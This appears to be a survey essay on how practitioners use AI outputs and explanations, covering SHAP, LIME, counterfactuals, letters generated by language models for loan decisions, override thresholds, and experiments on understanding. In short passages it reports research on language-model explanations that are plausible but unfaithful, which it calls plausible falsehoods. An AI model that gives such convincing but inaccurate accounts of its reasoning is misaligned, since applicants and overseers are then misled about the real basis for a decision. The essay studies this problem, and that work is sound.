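# How practitioners understand and use AI explanations and outputs in their decisions

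## The explanations and outputs practitioners work with

Practitioners are people who use the outputs of AI systems in their work, whether to decide a case, repair a model, form a hypothesis or comply with a rule. For example, a radiologist sees the probability that a scan shows a tumour, a loan officer sees a risk score, and a compliance analyst reads a summary written by a language model. Often the output comes with an explanation, which is anything shown with it to account for why the system produced it.

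Computers have offered such explanations for half a century. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. A model that learns from data may instead consist of hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights. Even its developers cannot read a reason off them, so people call it a black box. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the research field on this problem to a funding programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, started in 2016. Most of the field's methods are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after developers have trained the model. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short scorecard.

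### One refused loan, explained four ways

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) discuss an applicant from a public data set of 1970s German loans who wanted to borrow 5,096 Deutschmarks over 48 months. Their random forest, a model that averages the outputs of many decision trees, estimated a 70% chance that the applicant was a bad credit risk. The threshold for refusal was 25%.

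A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For this applicant, the length of the loan got the highest score and counted towards refusal, as did the second item, a checking account with less than 200 DM in it. The third, credit history, counted towards approval. These scores came from SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based this method on a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how far the prediction moves at each step. The size of each move depends on the order in which the features are revealed, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the average prediction and this applicant's.

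The arithmetic is easiest to see in a linear model, where (if the features are independent) each score is the feature's weight times the distance of the applicant's value from the average:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i])$$

A hypothetical bank's model adds one percentage point of risk for each month of the loan and two points for every 100 DM less in the account. The bank's average applicant asks for 20 months, holds 900 DM and has a predicted risk of 30%. The German applicant asks for 48 months and holds, say, 100 DM. Compared with the average, the loan's length adds 28 points and the balance adds 16. If credit history subtracts 4 points, the predicted risk is 30 + 28 + 16 − 4 = 70%.

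LIME, the other common method, fits a simple model to the black box's predictions near one case and uses the simple model as the explanation (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). For images and text, software usually shows the scores as a heatmap over the pixels or words. None of these numbers is quite as objective as it looks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof behind SHAP gives a unique answer only after someone has decided how to define the model's output when some features are unknown, and that this decision matters.

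A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. To find a counterfactual, a bank can run its model on altered copies of the application and look for the smallest change that gets the loan approved. At the imaginary bank, cutting the loan to 18 months lowers the risk only to 40%, which is still a refusal. Combining 18 months with a balance of 900 DM lowers it to 24%, and the loan is approved. A 12-month loan with a balance of 600 DM would also be approved. Which of these changes is smaller depends on how one weighs months against marks, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues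 that this should depend on how hard each change would be for the applicant. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the advice also assumes the bank will still be using the same model when the applicant comes back, which applicants may not realize.

An example-based explanation shows similar past cases and their outcomes. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) gives one for a home-equity applicant whom the model rated a bad risk. The software finds past applicants who fit the same short rule, ranks them by how many characteristics they share with the new applicant, and lists the closest. The model had also rated the three applicants in the published table bad risks; two turned out bad, and one kept up the payments. Such explanations depend on the measure of similarity, and *Towards Analogy-Based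 Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) remarks that users are unlikely to accept one case as an explanation of another if they cannot see why the two count as alike. The search for similar cases may also have little to do with how the model arrived at its score.

A generated explanation is a justification in ordinary language written by a language model. Such explanations are useful to lenders because neither a loan officer nor an applicant reads a row of signed numbers, as Pratama and Tseng (2026) note in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*. For the German applicant, Van den Bulck and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, for an explanation of at most 250 words. They gave it the application, some comparisons with accepted applicants, the predicted risk, the threshold and the three highest SHAP scores. The letter it wrote calls the 48-month term "dramatically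 longer" than is usual among approved applicants, says the credit history "actually worked in your favor", and recommends a term closer to 18 months.

That last piece of advice only resembles a counterfactual, because the prompt contained no information about what the random forest would predict for an 18-month loan. An applicant at the imaginary bank who followed the advice and changed nothing else would be refused again.

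A language model can also assess the application directly and then explain its assessment, without using SHAP scores. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats such self-explanations as "unverified rationales". Many current models also produce a chain of thought, which is step-by-step written reasoning that comes before or with the answer. Whether this text accurately records the model's computation is an empirical question.

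### The model and the world

"The short balance raised the risk score" is a fact about the model and does not prove that the applicant would have defaulted. Afroogh and colleagues generalize this point, saying that XAI methods by default explain the model and not the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of somebody who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. The counterfactual "If you weren't a Capricorn, I would trust you less" is accurate, but it contains no information about whether the person is trustworthy.

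Much of the trouble comes from the word "important", which can mean several things. *Null importance* (2026) separates statistical, predictive, functional and causal relevance. For income in a loan model, these mean roughly that income and default are associated in the data, that knowing income improves the forecast, that the model's output changes when the income field changes, and that a raise would make this person likelier to repay. Feature attributions bear most directly on how the model's output changes, and they don't guarantee even that a feature is associated with the outcome in the data. Afroogh and colleagues describe how a loan model can rely on age when age has no relation to default, because it uses age to correct another variable that is related to default.

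*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that counterfactuals have the advantage of always being true of the model, since they consist of its actual predictions. But if the German applicant borrowed 800 DM from a brother, deposited it in the account and shortened the loan to 18 months, the imaginary bank would now approve the loan, even though part of the improvement in the score would come from money the applicant owes the brother.

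Of the four explanations, only the table of past cases includes information about what borrowers later did. The generated letter compares the applicant with "approved applicants", meaning people the model accepted, whether or not they repaid.

### Faithful and convincing

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that doing so is dangerous.

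The German applicant's credit history shows that an explanation can be faithful to the model without being plausible, or the reverse. The history is labelled "critical" in the data, yet for this model it counted in the applicant's favour. A letter saying that a critical credit history helped the application would be faithful, but most readers would think it was a mistake. If the letter instead falsely said that the history raised concerns about repayment, they would accept it without question. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such a statement a plausible falsehood.

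A reader with only the letter cannot tell whether its explanation is faithful or merely plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg make roughly this argument against asking people to rate faithfulness. Raters who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. This is a particular concern for language models, because developers train them partly on human ratings of their answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this training may make the models' explanations of their own answers less faithful.

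A text can be faithful to different things. Van den Bulck and colleagues check their letters against the SHAP scores, but Pratama and Tseng describe such scores as "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it", so a letter can match them perfectly and still repeat any errors in them. For language models, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "faithful". A summary is faithful to its input if it sticks to the documents, while written reasoning is faithful if its steps reflect how the model reached the answer. A summary of a patient's notes can therefore be faithful to the notes without telling a doctor why the model recommended surgery.

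Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers test faithfulness through proxies, such as deleting the supposedly important words and seeing whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating these proxies as an open problem, because their results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful in every case. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and inputs, and whether that is enough for its purpose.

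### Four uses

People want explanations for different purposes, even at one bank. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a loan officer who wants to check a recommendation, a refused applicant who wants to know what to change, and an executive who wants assurance about the model as a whole. The officer and the applicant need a local explanation, which covers a single prediction, while the executive needs a global explanation of the model's overall behaviour.

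When deciding a case, a loan officer has to judge whether the model's prediction is right for that applicant. An explanation helps if it adds information beyond the file and the score, and if that information helps her tell right predictions from wrong ones. It can do this without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, although none of the highlights would accurately show what the model did.

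**Debugging a model.** That system would be worthless to a developer, who needs to know what the model really responds to, above all where it goes wrong. Often she is looking for a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as the number of a branch that happened to handle the bank's worst year of loans. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) treats debugging as a decision problem in which the developer sees the data, the predictions and the explanations, chooses a repaired model, and gets a payoff equal to its accuracy on new data. By that standard, an explanation that teaches her a lot has no value unless it leads to a better model.

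Researchers sometimes train a model to form hypotheses about the thing it predicts. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) treats this as a separate use, for which explanations have to be robust and consistent. If a finding from a model of loan defaults disappears when someone retrains the model, it probably wasn't about borrowers. Even a stable explanation may not identify the cause, since the SHAP scores could look the same whether long loans cause defaults or people who are short of money ask for long loans. The explanation can suggest which study to run next, but support for the hypothesis has to come from that study.

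Lenders in many jurisdictions must give refused applicants reasons. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) holds that compliance and forensic work require the true reason for a decision, so a plausible but false explanation is a serious failure there. The recipient must also be able to use the explanation. Wachter and colleagues say an affected person may want to understand the decision, contest it, and learn what would change it. An explanation can be accurate without meeting these needs. In a sample dialogue from *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), a chatbot tells an applicant that a credit score of 580 "contributed -0.35 to the decision". Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe credit-agency notices that list a customer's low credit use as a strength and the same customer's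 small number of accounts as a weakness. Both statements may be correct, but the customer still doesn't know whether to open another account.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance means acting on an AI output. Trust is an attitude, which Afroogh and colleagues define as psychological confidence in a system. The two often occur together, but not always. A loan officer under time pressure may always follow a model she thinks poorly of, while a colleague who praises it in a questionnaire may regularly overrule it. Reliance should therefore be measured from behaviour rather than from questionnaires about trust.

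Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is overriding it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both, which is hard because practitioners don't know at the moment of decision whether the AI is right. Their rate of agreement with the AI doesn't measure appropriate reliance, because someone who always agrees will seem to rely on it appropriately whenever it is right.

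Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Suppose a bank officer alone judges 80 of 100 applications correctly and the model judges 85 correctly. If she adopts all the model's answers, she improves to 85, but the bank could have had that result without her. She could reach 88 by correcting five of the model's 15 errors while wrongly overriding two of its correct answers. An explanation contributes to that result only if it helps her choose which answers to override.

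### Kinds of evidence

Theory can establish when an explanation could improve a decision, given assumptions about what the practitioner already knows. Experiments can test whether real people meet those assumptions. When researchers randomly assign participants to see an explanation or not, they can attribute a difference in decisions to the explanation, at least for that task and those participants, who may be students with nothing at stake.

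Some tests examine the model without involving users. Researchers may alter an input and check whether the explanation changes as it should. They may also set up an auditing game, in which investigators look for a behaviour that others have deliberately trained into a model, so the findings can be checked against a known answer. These tests can expose an unfaithful explanation, but they don't show how a doctor would have used it.

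Observing practitioners at work captures deadlines, habits and office politics that laboratory studies don't reproduce. But these observations rarely include a comparison group, and researchers often never learn which decisions were right. A bank, for example, doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Surveys are cheaper and reach more people, but they record what practitioners say about themselves, so they are better evidence of trust than of reliance.

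A case report can show that a use of AI is possible, for instance when a scientist draws a hypothesis from a model and then confirms it in the laboratory. Because few people write up hypotheses that failed, such reports don't show how often this happens. Legal records document what an institution had to disclose and what a court or regulator accepted as a reason, but only in disputes that someone thought worth bringing.

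## Theory: when an explanation can improve a decision

Suppose a loan officer has an application and a model's risk score, and the software adds a list of SHAP scores. If she were an ideal decision-maker, the list would not improve her decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* proves this for any explanation that a fixed procedure computes from the case and the prediction. The proof assumes a user who knows how often each combination of application, score and explanation ends in default, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. She could already infer anything relevant to the loan in the SHAP list, because the list follows from the application and the model's output. Even a table of similar past borrowers would add nothing, because she knows how often such borrowers repay.

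The proof doesn't cover an explanation that adds new facts, such as a court record missing from the file. Otherwise, an explanation can only help people who fall short of the ideal. One officer may read the file imperfectly and find it easier to learn how SHAP scores relate to default than how fifty fields do. Another may understand the risks but choose badly under time pressure, and an explanation could help her judge when to fall back on the model's answer. Someone who has no idea how applications or predictions relate to default would get nothing from either kind of help and would need to be told how likely the prediction is to be right.

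### How much there is to gain

The framework starts from a decision problem, which consists of the possible actions, the unknown state of the world, the probability of each state, and a payoff for every combination of action and state. The paper's main example is a physician deciding whether to perform a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy patient, and a fixed value in between, such as 0.5, for doing nothing.

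Imagine that 40% of patients have the disease. A physician who knows only this should do no biopsies, for an average payoff of 0.5. Now let the X-rays divide the patients into two equal groups with risks of 70% and 10%. An ideal physician does biopsies on the first group only and averages (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. The difference of 0.1 is what the framework calls the theoretic value of explanation:

$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing$$

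Here $R$ is the ideal user's expected payoff, given either the features of the case ($X$) or no information about it ($\varnothing$). The quantity is the most anyone could gain by making perfect use of each case's features and, despite its name, doesn't depend on the explanation. Where it is close to zero, there is little point in designing explanations for that decision.

An explanation, $Z$, may supply some of this value alone. Suppose a physician sees only whether a heatmap highlights the heart, which it does for half the patients. Of these patients, 60% have the disease, compared with 20% of the others. Her best average payoff is then 0.55, so the heatmap supplies half of the possible gain and the rest has to come from the X-ray. In the paper's calculation on real hospital records, the theoretic value is about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff without information. Similar past cases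 supplied more of this value than LIME or SHAP did, but every explanation supplied far less than the total.

People also know things already. To allow for this, the framework takes the decisions they make without the explanation, $A$, and gives those to the ideal user. Two more differences follow:

$$\Delta_{\text{compl}} = R_X - R_A \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{ind-compl}} = R_{A \cup Z} - R_A$$

The left quantity is the part of the case's value that people's own judgments miss. The right quantity is how much of that part the explanation supplies by itself. A heatmap that highlights only what every physician already notices would score zero on the right quantity, however accurate it is.

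All of these are upper bounds on what people actually gain from an explanation. The actual gain, called the explanation's behavioural value, is the difference in average payoff between people who receive the explanation and people who don't, ideally measured in a randomized experiment.

### Two experiments, re-analysed

*Explanations are a Means to an End* applies these measures to two earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive.

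Participants were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, so explanations had a lot of room to help. Heatmaps and similar example reviews each supplied about 40–50% of the theoretic value on their own, and 26–39% of the value that people's own judgments had missed. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with heatmaps and 8 with examples. For book and beer reviews, most explanations added almost nothing to what participants had already worked out from the text, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. Researchers could have predicted this failure by running a pilot in which people judged reviews without explanations.

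The account fits less well with the finding that heatmaps highlighting random words raised accuracy on hotel reviews by 7 points, since random words contain no information about whether a review is fake. The model classified about 87% of these reviews correctly and unaided participants about 51%, so anything that made people agree with the model more often would have raised their scores. A positive behavioural value therefore doesn't show that people used the information in the explanation.

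Useful information can also go unused. The paper sets up an audit in which a judge uses descriptions of a model's internal features to decide whether the model was trained on toxic comments. Three features contained nearly all the information the judge needed, yet they improved the judge's accuracy by only 2 points. The judge was a language model, so this illustrates the method but is weak evidence about human auditors.

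### When overriding the model pays

If only accuracy matters and there are two possible answers, the conditions for a useful override are easy to derive. Let the model be right with probability $a$. The officer overrides a share $w$ of its wrong answers and a share $r$ of its right ones. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, split final accuracy into the right answers a person leaves alone and the wrong answers she overrides:

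$$\text{accuracy} = a(1-r) + (1-a)w$$

Always following the model gives an accuracy of $a$. Her overrides improve on that only if $(1-a)w$ is greater than $ar$, which means

$$\frac{w}{r} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If an officer overrides half of a model's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, $w/r$ is 5. With a model that is right 80% of the time, 200 applications include 40 wrong answers. She corrects 20 of these and spoils 16 of the 160 right ones, so accuracy rises to 82%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, she corrects 5 of the 10 wrong answers and spoils 19 of the 190 right ones, so accuracy falls to 88%. She overrides wrong and right answers at the same rates as before, but there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

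| Model's accuracy | $w/r$ needed | Accuracy with this officer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 78% | +8 points |
| 80% | 4 | 82% | +2 points |
| 90% | 9 | 86% | −4 points |
| 95% | 19 | 88% | −7 points |
| 99% | 99 | 89.6% | −9.4 points |

She breaks even with a model that is right about 83% of the time. Put another way, more than half of a person's overrides have to hit wrong answers. (For complementary performance, the result must also beat what she could do alone.)

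Measured override rates can fall well short of the required ratio. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time, so they needed to override wrong answers at three times the rate of right ones just to match the advice's accuracy. Participants who saw only the advice overrode about 44% of the wrong answers and 32% of the right ones, a ratio of 1.4. They were right 62% of the time, 13 points less than if they had always agreed.

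Another group also saw explanations and separate assessments of the photos and the specifications. They overrode only 35% of the model's wrong answers, but their accuracy was still higher, at 67%, because they also overrode fewer of its right answers, about 23%. Schoeffer and colleagues had pointed out that an explanation can raise accuracy this way, by making people follow the model more often, without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

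**Suspicion and discrimination.** An officer who simply becomes more suspicious will override more answers of both kinds. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) separates suspicion from the ability to spot errors by using signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell a signal from noise. The ability is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(w) - \Phi^{-1}(r)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The officer in the table has a $d'$ of about 1.28. The car buyers had about 0.3 with the advice alone and about 0.4 with everything shown.

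With the same $d'$, the officer could instead maximize accuracy by overriding only when the evidence in front of her is at least $a/(1-a)$ times as likely to occur with a wrong answer as with a right one. In the standard normal model, this means that with the 80% model she overrides 33% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones, and reaches 83.2% accuracy. With the 95% model she overrides 5% of the wrong answers and 0.2% of the right ones, and reaches 95.1%. This rule keeps her from lowering overall accuracy, but she adds only 3.2 percentage points to the first model and 0.1 to the second. To add more, she would need a higher $d'$, which an explanation is meant to provide.

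People seem to have little ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice to start with. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 judgments from ten data sets, on tasks including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. In the data sets that included explanations, the explanations did not clearly improve this ability overall.

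In the same analysis, where a person had been right and the AI wrong, a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer disagreed with it only 47% of the time. So the AI's errors tended to be on cases that people also found hard. If better models first stop making the errors that are easy to spot, $w$ will fall as the required ratio rises.

The threshold treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are in medicine. If missing a tumour is 20 times as bad as recalling a healthy patient, a radiologist should override a "clear" reading whenever the chance of a tumour is above 1 in 21. Most of those overrides will be wrong and accuracy will drop, but patients will be better off overall.

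**More than two answers.** In a yes/no decision, rejecting a wrong answer automatically gives the right one. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the correct one. If she succeeds with probability $q$, the condition becomes

$$\frac{w}{r} > \frac{a}{(1-a)\,q}$$

When $a$ is 80% and $q$ is one half, the required ratio doubles from 4 to 8. The officer from the table would reach only 77%, so her overrides would do harm even with the weaker model. Someone who guesses among four remaining diagnoses has a $q$ of one quarter and needs a ratio of 16.

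Detecting an AI's errors and correcting them are separate skills. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who classify images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. The AI's explanations let both of them recognize every time whether it is right, and when it is wrong they classify the image themselves. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 82%, and Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. Both catch every AI error, so the 27-point difference comes entirely from how accurate they are without help.

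### Making the answer cheaper to check

Avery and Blake gain even from a very bad AI because they never override a right answer, so $r$ is zero and every model passes the threshold. Fok and Weld argue that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the answer in this way.

Their clearest example is a maze. The AI says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. With no explanation, a person has to solve the maze herself or take the answer on trust. If the AI draws the path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. NP-complete problems, a large class in computer science, are similar in that a solution may take exponentially long to find but is quick to check.

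Suppose a loan officer sees a 70% risk score with SHAP scores. She learns that the 48-month term added 28 points, but even the full list can't tell her whether the applicant will default, partly because that depends on events that haven't happened yet. Two applicants with identical files may get the same recommendation, and one may repay while the other defaults. No explanation computed from the files could have separated them. Fok and Weld conclude that it is unfair to call reliance inappropriate because of how a case turned out. They would instead judge it by whether following the AI had the better expected outcome at the time.

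The same format of explanation can let people check one answer but not another. A highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia lets a reader confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't let them confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

The cost of checking matters as well. Suppose a task takes $s$ minutes to solve, an explanation takes $c$ minutes to check, and the person solves the task herself whenever the check fails. Using the AI then takes $c + (1-a)s$ minutes on average, which saves time only if

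$$c < a\,s$$

Suppose a task takes ten minutes by hand and a model gets it right 80% of the time. If a person checks every answer and does the task by hand when the answer is wrong, a one-minute check brings the average time down to three minutes, while an eight-minute check saves nothing. Unlike with overriding, a more accurate model helps here. At 95% accuracy, the average with a one-minute check is a minute and a half. Maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues support the idea that making checks easier can be enough to improve decisions.

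A check may also be able to confirm an answer but not rule it out. A path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution, so the person has to start from scratch. And a path to one exit is little help in deciding which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each.

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments as evidence. In all five tasks where the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in three of the other 24, and in those three, showing only the prediction and a confidence score had also been enough. However, Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves after the results were known. Four of the five successes also involved answering questions, so something else about such tasks could be responsible.

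*Explanations are a Means to an End* disputes the general claim that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the model's answer. An explanation may also help because it correlates with the model being right, or because it warns people that the model is unreliable, so they rely on their own knowledge instead. Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation-highlighting system would help in this way, although nobody can verify an answer from highlighted punctuation. But users can benefit from a correlation only after they have learned it, which takes feedback on many cases, whereas anyone who understands mazes can check a path the first time they see one. Verification therefore can't be strictly necessary, but it looks more dependable where the task allows it.

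### What feature attributions leave open

People also use explanations to work out what the model would do if an input changed, such as whether a slightly shorter loan would lower the predicted risk. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for many models, people can't answer such questions from SHAP scores.

Their theorems apply to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the same score it would get if its effect were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, have both properties.

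To see the problem, imagine two models that use only the length of the loan. Both predict a 70% risk for a 48-month loan and average 42% over the bank's past customers. By completeness, loan length has a SHAP score of 28 points in both. But shortening the loan by a few months lowers the predicted risk in one model and raises it in the other, perhaps because the second model learned from an unusually good batch of 48-month loans. The averages can still match because the models' predictions for much shorter or longer loans offset the difference.

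The general proof does the same thing with many features. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution score, there is a model that has both. This requires some of the comparison cases to lie outside that neighbourhood, and a family of models flexible enough to do one thing near the applicant and something else further away. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. If someone uses the scores to sort models into those where raising a feature raises the output and those where it doesn't, her worst-case success rates on the two groups can't add up to more than 100%, a total she could also reach by tossing a coin.

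A positive score therefore doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature. Researchers have made such inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measured result.

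The paper gives some evidence that the problem extends beyond worst cases. Even for a very simple family of curves, the sign of the score is wrong for at least a quarter of the models. In experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, with ten neural networks trained on each, SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

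The theorems still allow some ways of predicting how a model will respond to a change. For a linear model, such as the imaginary bank's, attribution scores give the right answer. For a tiny change, the model's gradient, meaning the slope of its output at that point, is reliable. For larger changes, one can run the model again with the feature altered, which is what a counterfactual explanation does. This is easy with one feature, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90% of the models that respond to a watermark of ten pixels, with no false alarms, provided the model's output doesn't change too steeply. The theorems also don't rule out that attribution scores could help someone guess whether a prediction is correct, since that is a different question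 from how the model would respond to a change.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result about ranking features that carry nearly the same information, such as income and credit limit. The proof was checked by computer in the language Lean. Two equally accurate models may rely on different features, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the bank retrains. A ranking that stays the same must either misdescribe one of the models or leave the two features unordered. This matters most to researchers who draw hypotheses from a ranking, and it is separate from the disagreements between attribution methods that arise in legal disputes.

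### People who are not ideal

The theory takes $w$ and $r$ as given, so it cannot predict how a heatmap or a paragraph of text will change them. Intuition can also be far off, as the car-price experiment shows. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments from photos and specifications agreed. An ideal user who knew this would have ignored the agreement. Showing people the two assessments changed almost nothing when they conflicted. When they agreed, it made people follow right answers more often (80% of the time instead of 71%) and override wrong answers less often (25% instead of 37.5%), although this last comparison rests on only eight cars. The researchers had predicted that showing the assessments would help most when they conflicted, because the conflict would prompt people to look harder.

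## Experiments on what people understand from an explanation

A loan officer who understands a model should be able to predict roughly what it will do with the next application, and the standard test of understanding builds on this idea. In forward simulation, people see a new case, usually with an explanation, and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines it, they see one case with its output and explanation, and predict what the model would do with an altered version. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses the same term for a slightly different task, in which people must change one feature so that the output changes.

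An answer is correct if it matches what the model does, even when the model is wrong. If the model would wrongly refuse a reliable borrower, a participant who predicts the refusal scores a point. The test therefore doesn't measure the quality of the participant's own lending decisions.

People can often predict a model's output without understanding the model, which makes understanding harder to test. For example, they can guess that an image classifier will label a clear photo of a dog "dog". *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ruled out such guesses by using meaningless wiggly curves. Each curve contained one peak or valley that mattered, among random ones that looked much the same. A simulated AI put the curve in class A if the one that mattered was a peak and class B if it was a valley. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that mattered, but participants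 had to work out what to look for there. They practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each guess, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback.

The researchers split the 200 participants into four groups. One group saw fully correct heatmaps. For the others, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch. Participants with correct heatmaps predicted the AI with an average accuracy of 69%, and the other groups averaged 62.5%, 54% and 52.5%, respectively. Guessing would give 50%. The first drop could be due to chance, but at 70% overlap the heatmaps had become nearly useless for predicting the AI. No group worked without heatmaps, so it is unclear whether the shifted ones misled people or just failed to help.

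Even a perfect heatmap helped only some people. With correct highlighting, 23 of 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves, while many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule afterwards. Of the other 11, nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have struggled to put a shape into words, but others may have learned a trick that worked on these curves and could fail on a different kind of case, without learning the AI's rule.

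### The feeling of understanding

Asking people whether they understand is much easier than testing them, but less reliable, because people tend to think they understand things far more deeply than they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik and colleagues applied the idea to AI, arguing that simple explanations of single predictions can make people overestimate how well they understand the whole model.

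In the curve experiment, 59% of participants with correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% of those with the worst heatmaps, whose predictions of the AI were barely better than chance. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy when the heatmaps were correct (0.28 to 0.43), but most of the correlations were close to zero when the heatmaps were shifted. Ratings were therefore least informative when the explanation was bad, and practitioners usually can't tell how good their heatmaps are.

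Generated explanations can have a similar effect. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave 28 volunteers yes/no questions that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, had already answered. The volunteers predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without seeing its explanation of the original answer and then after seeing it. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

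Hong and Roth count this as an improvement, but with so few people it could be chance. The explanations tended to help when they contained a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. When the follow-up changed an assumption behind the original question, volunteers were right 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it. Some explanations also contained persuasive details that were irrelevant to the next answer. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

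Researchers sometimes use language models instead of people for this test to save money. In the same study, explanations improved the volunteers' predictions by 2 percentage points. They improved a stronger language model's predictions by about 15 points and a weaker one's by about 30, so neither model's gain would have been a good guide to the volunteers' gain.

Satisfaction questionnaires have the same weakness as ratings of understanding. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), ten novices and ten machine-learning experts used SHAP and two other explanation tools in a no-code program for building models. At least 80% completed each task. Novices were somewhat happier with the explanations, while experts more often found them incomplete. Nobody had to predict the model's output, so the result doesn't show which group understood the model better. The experts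 may have been less satisfied because they could see what was missing.

### Reading too much into an explanation

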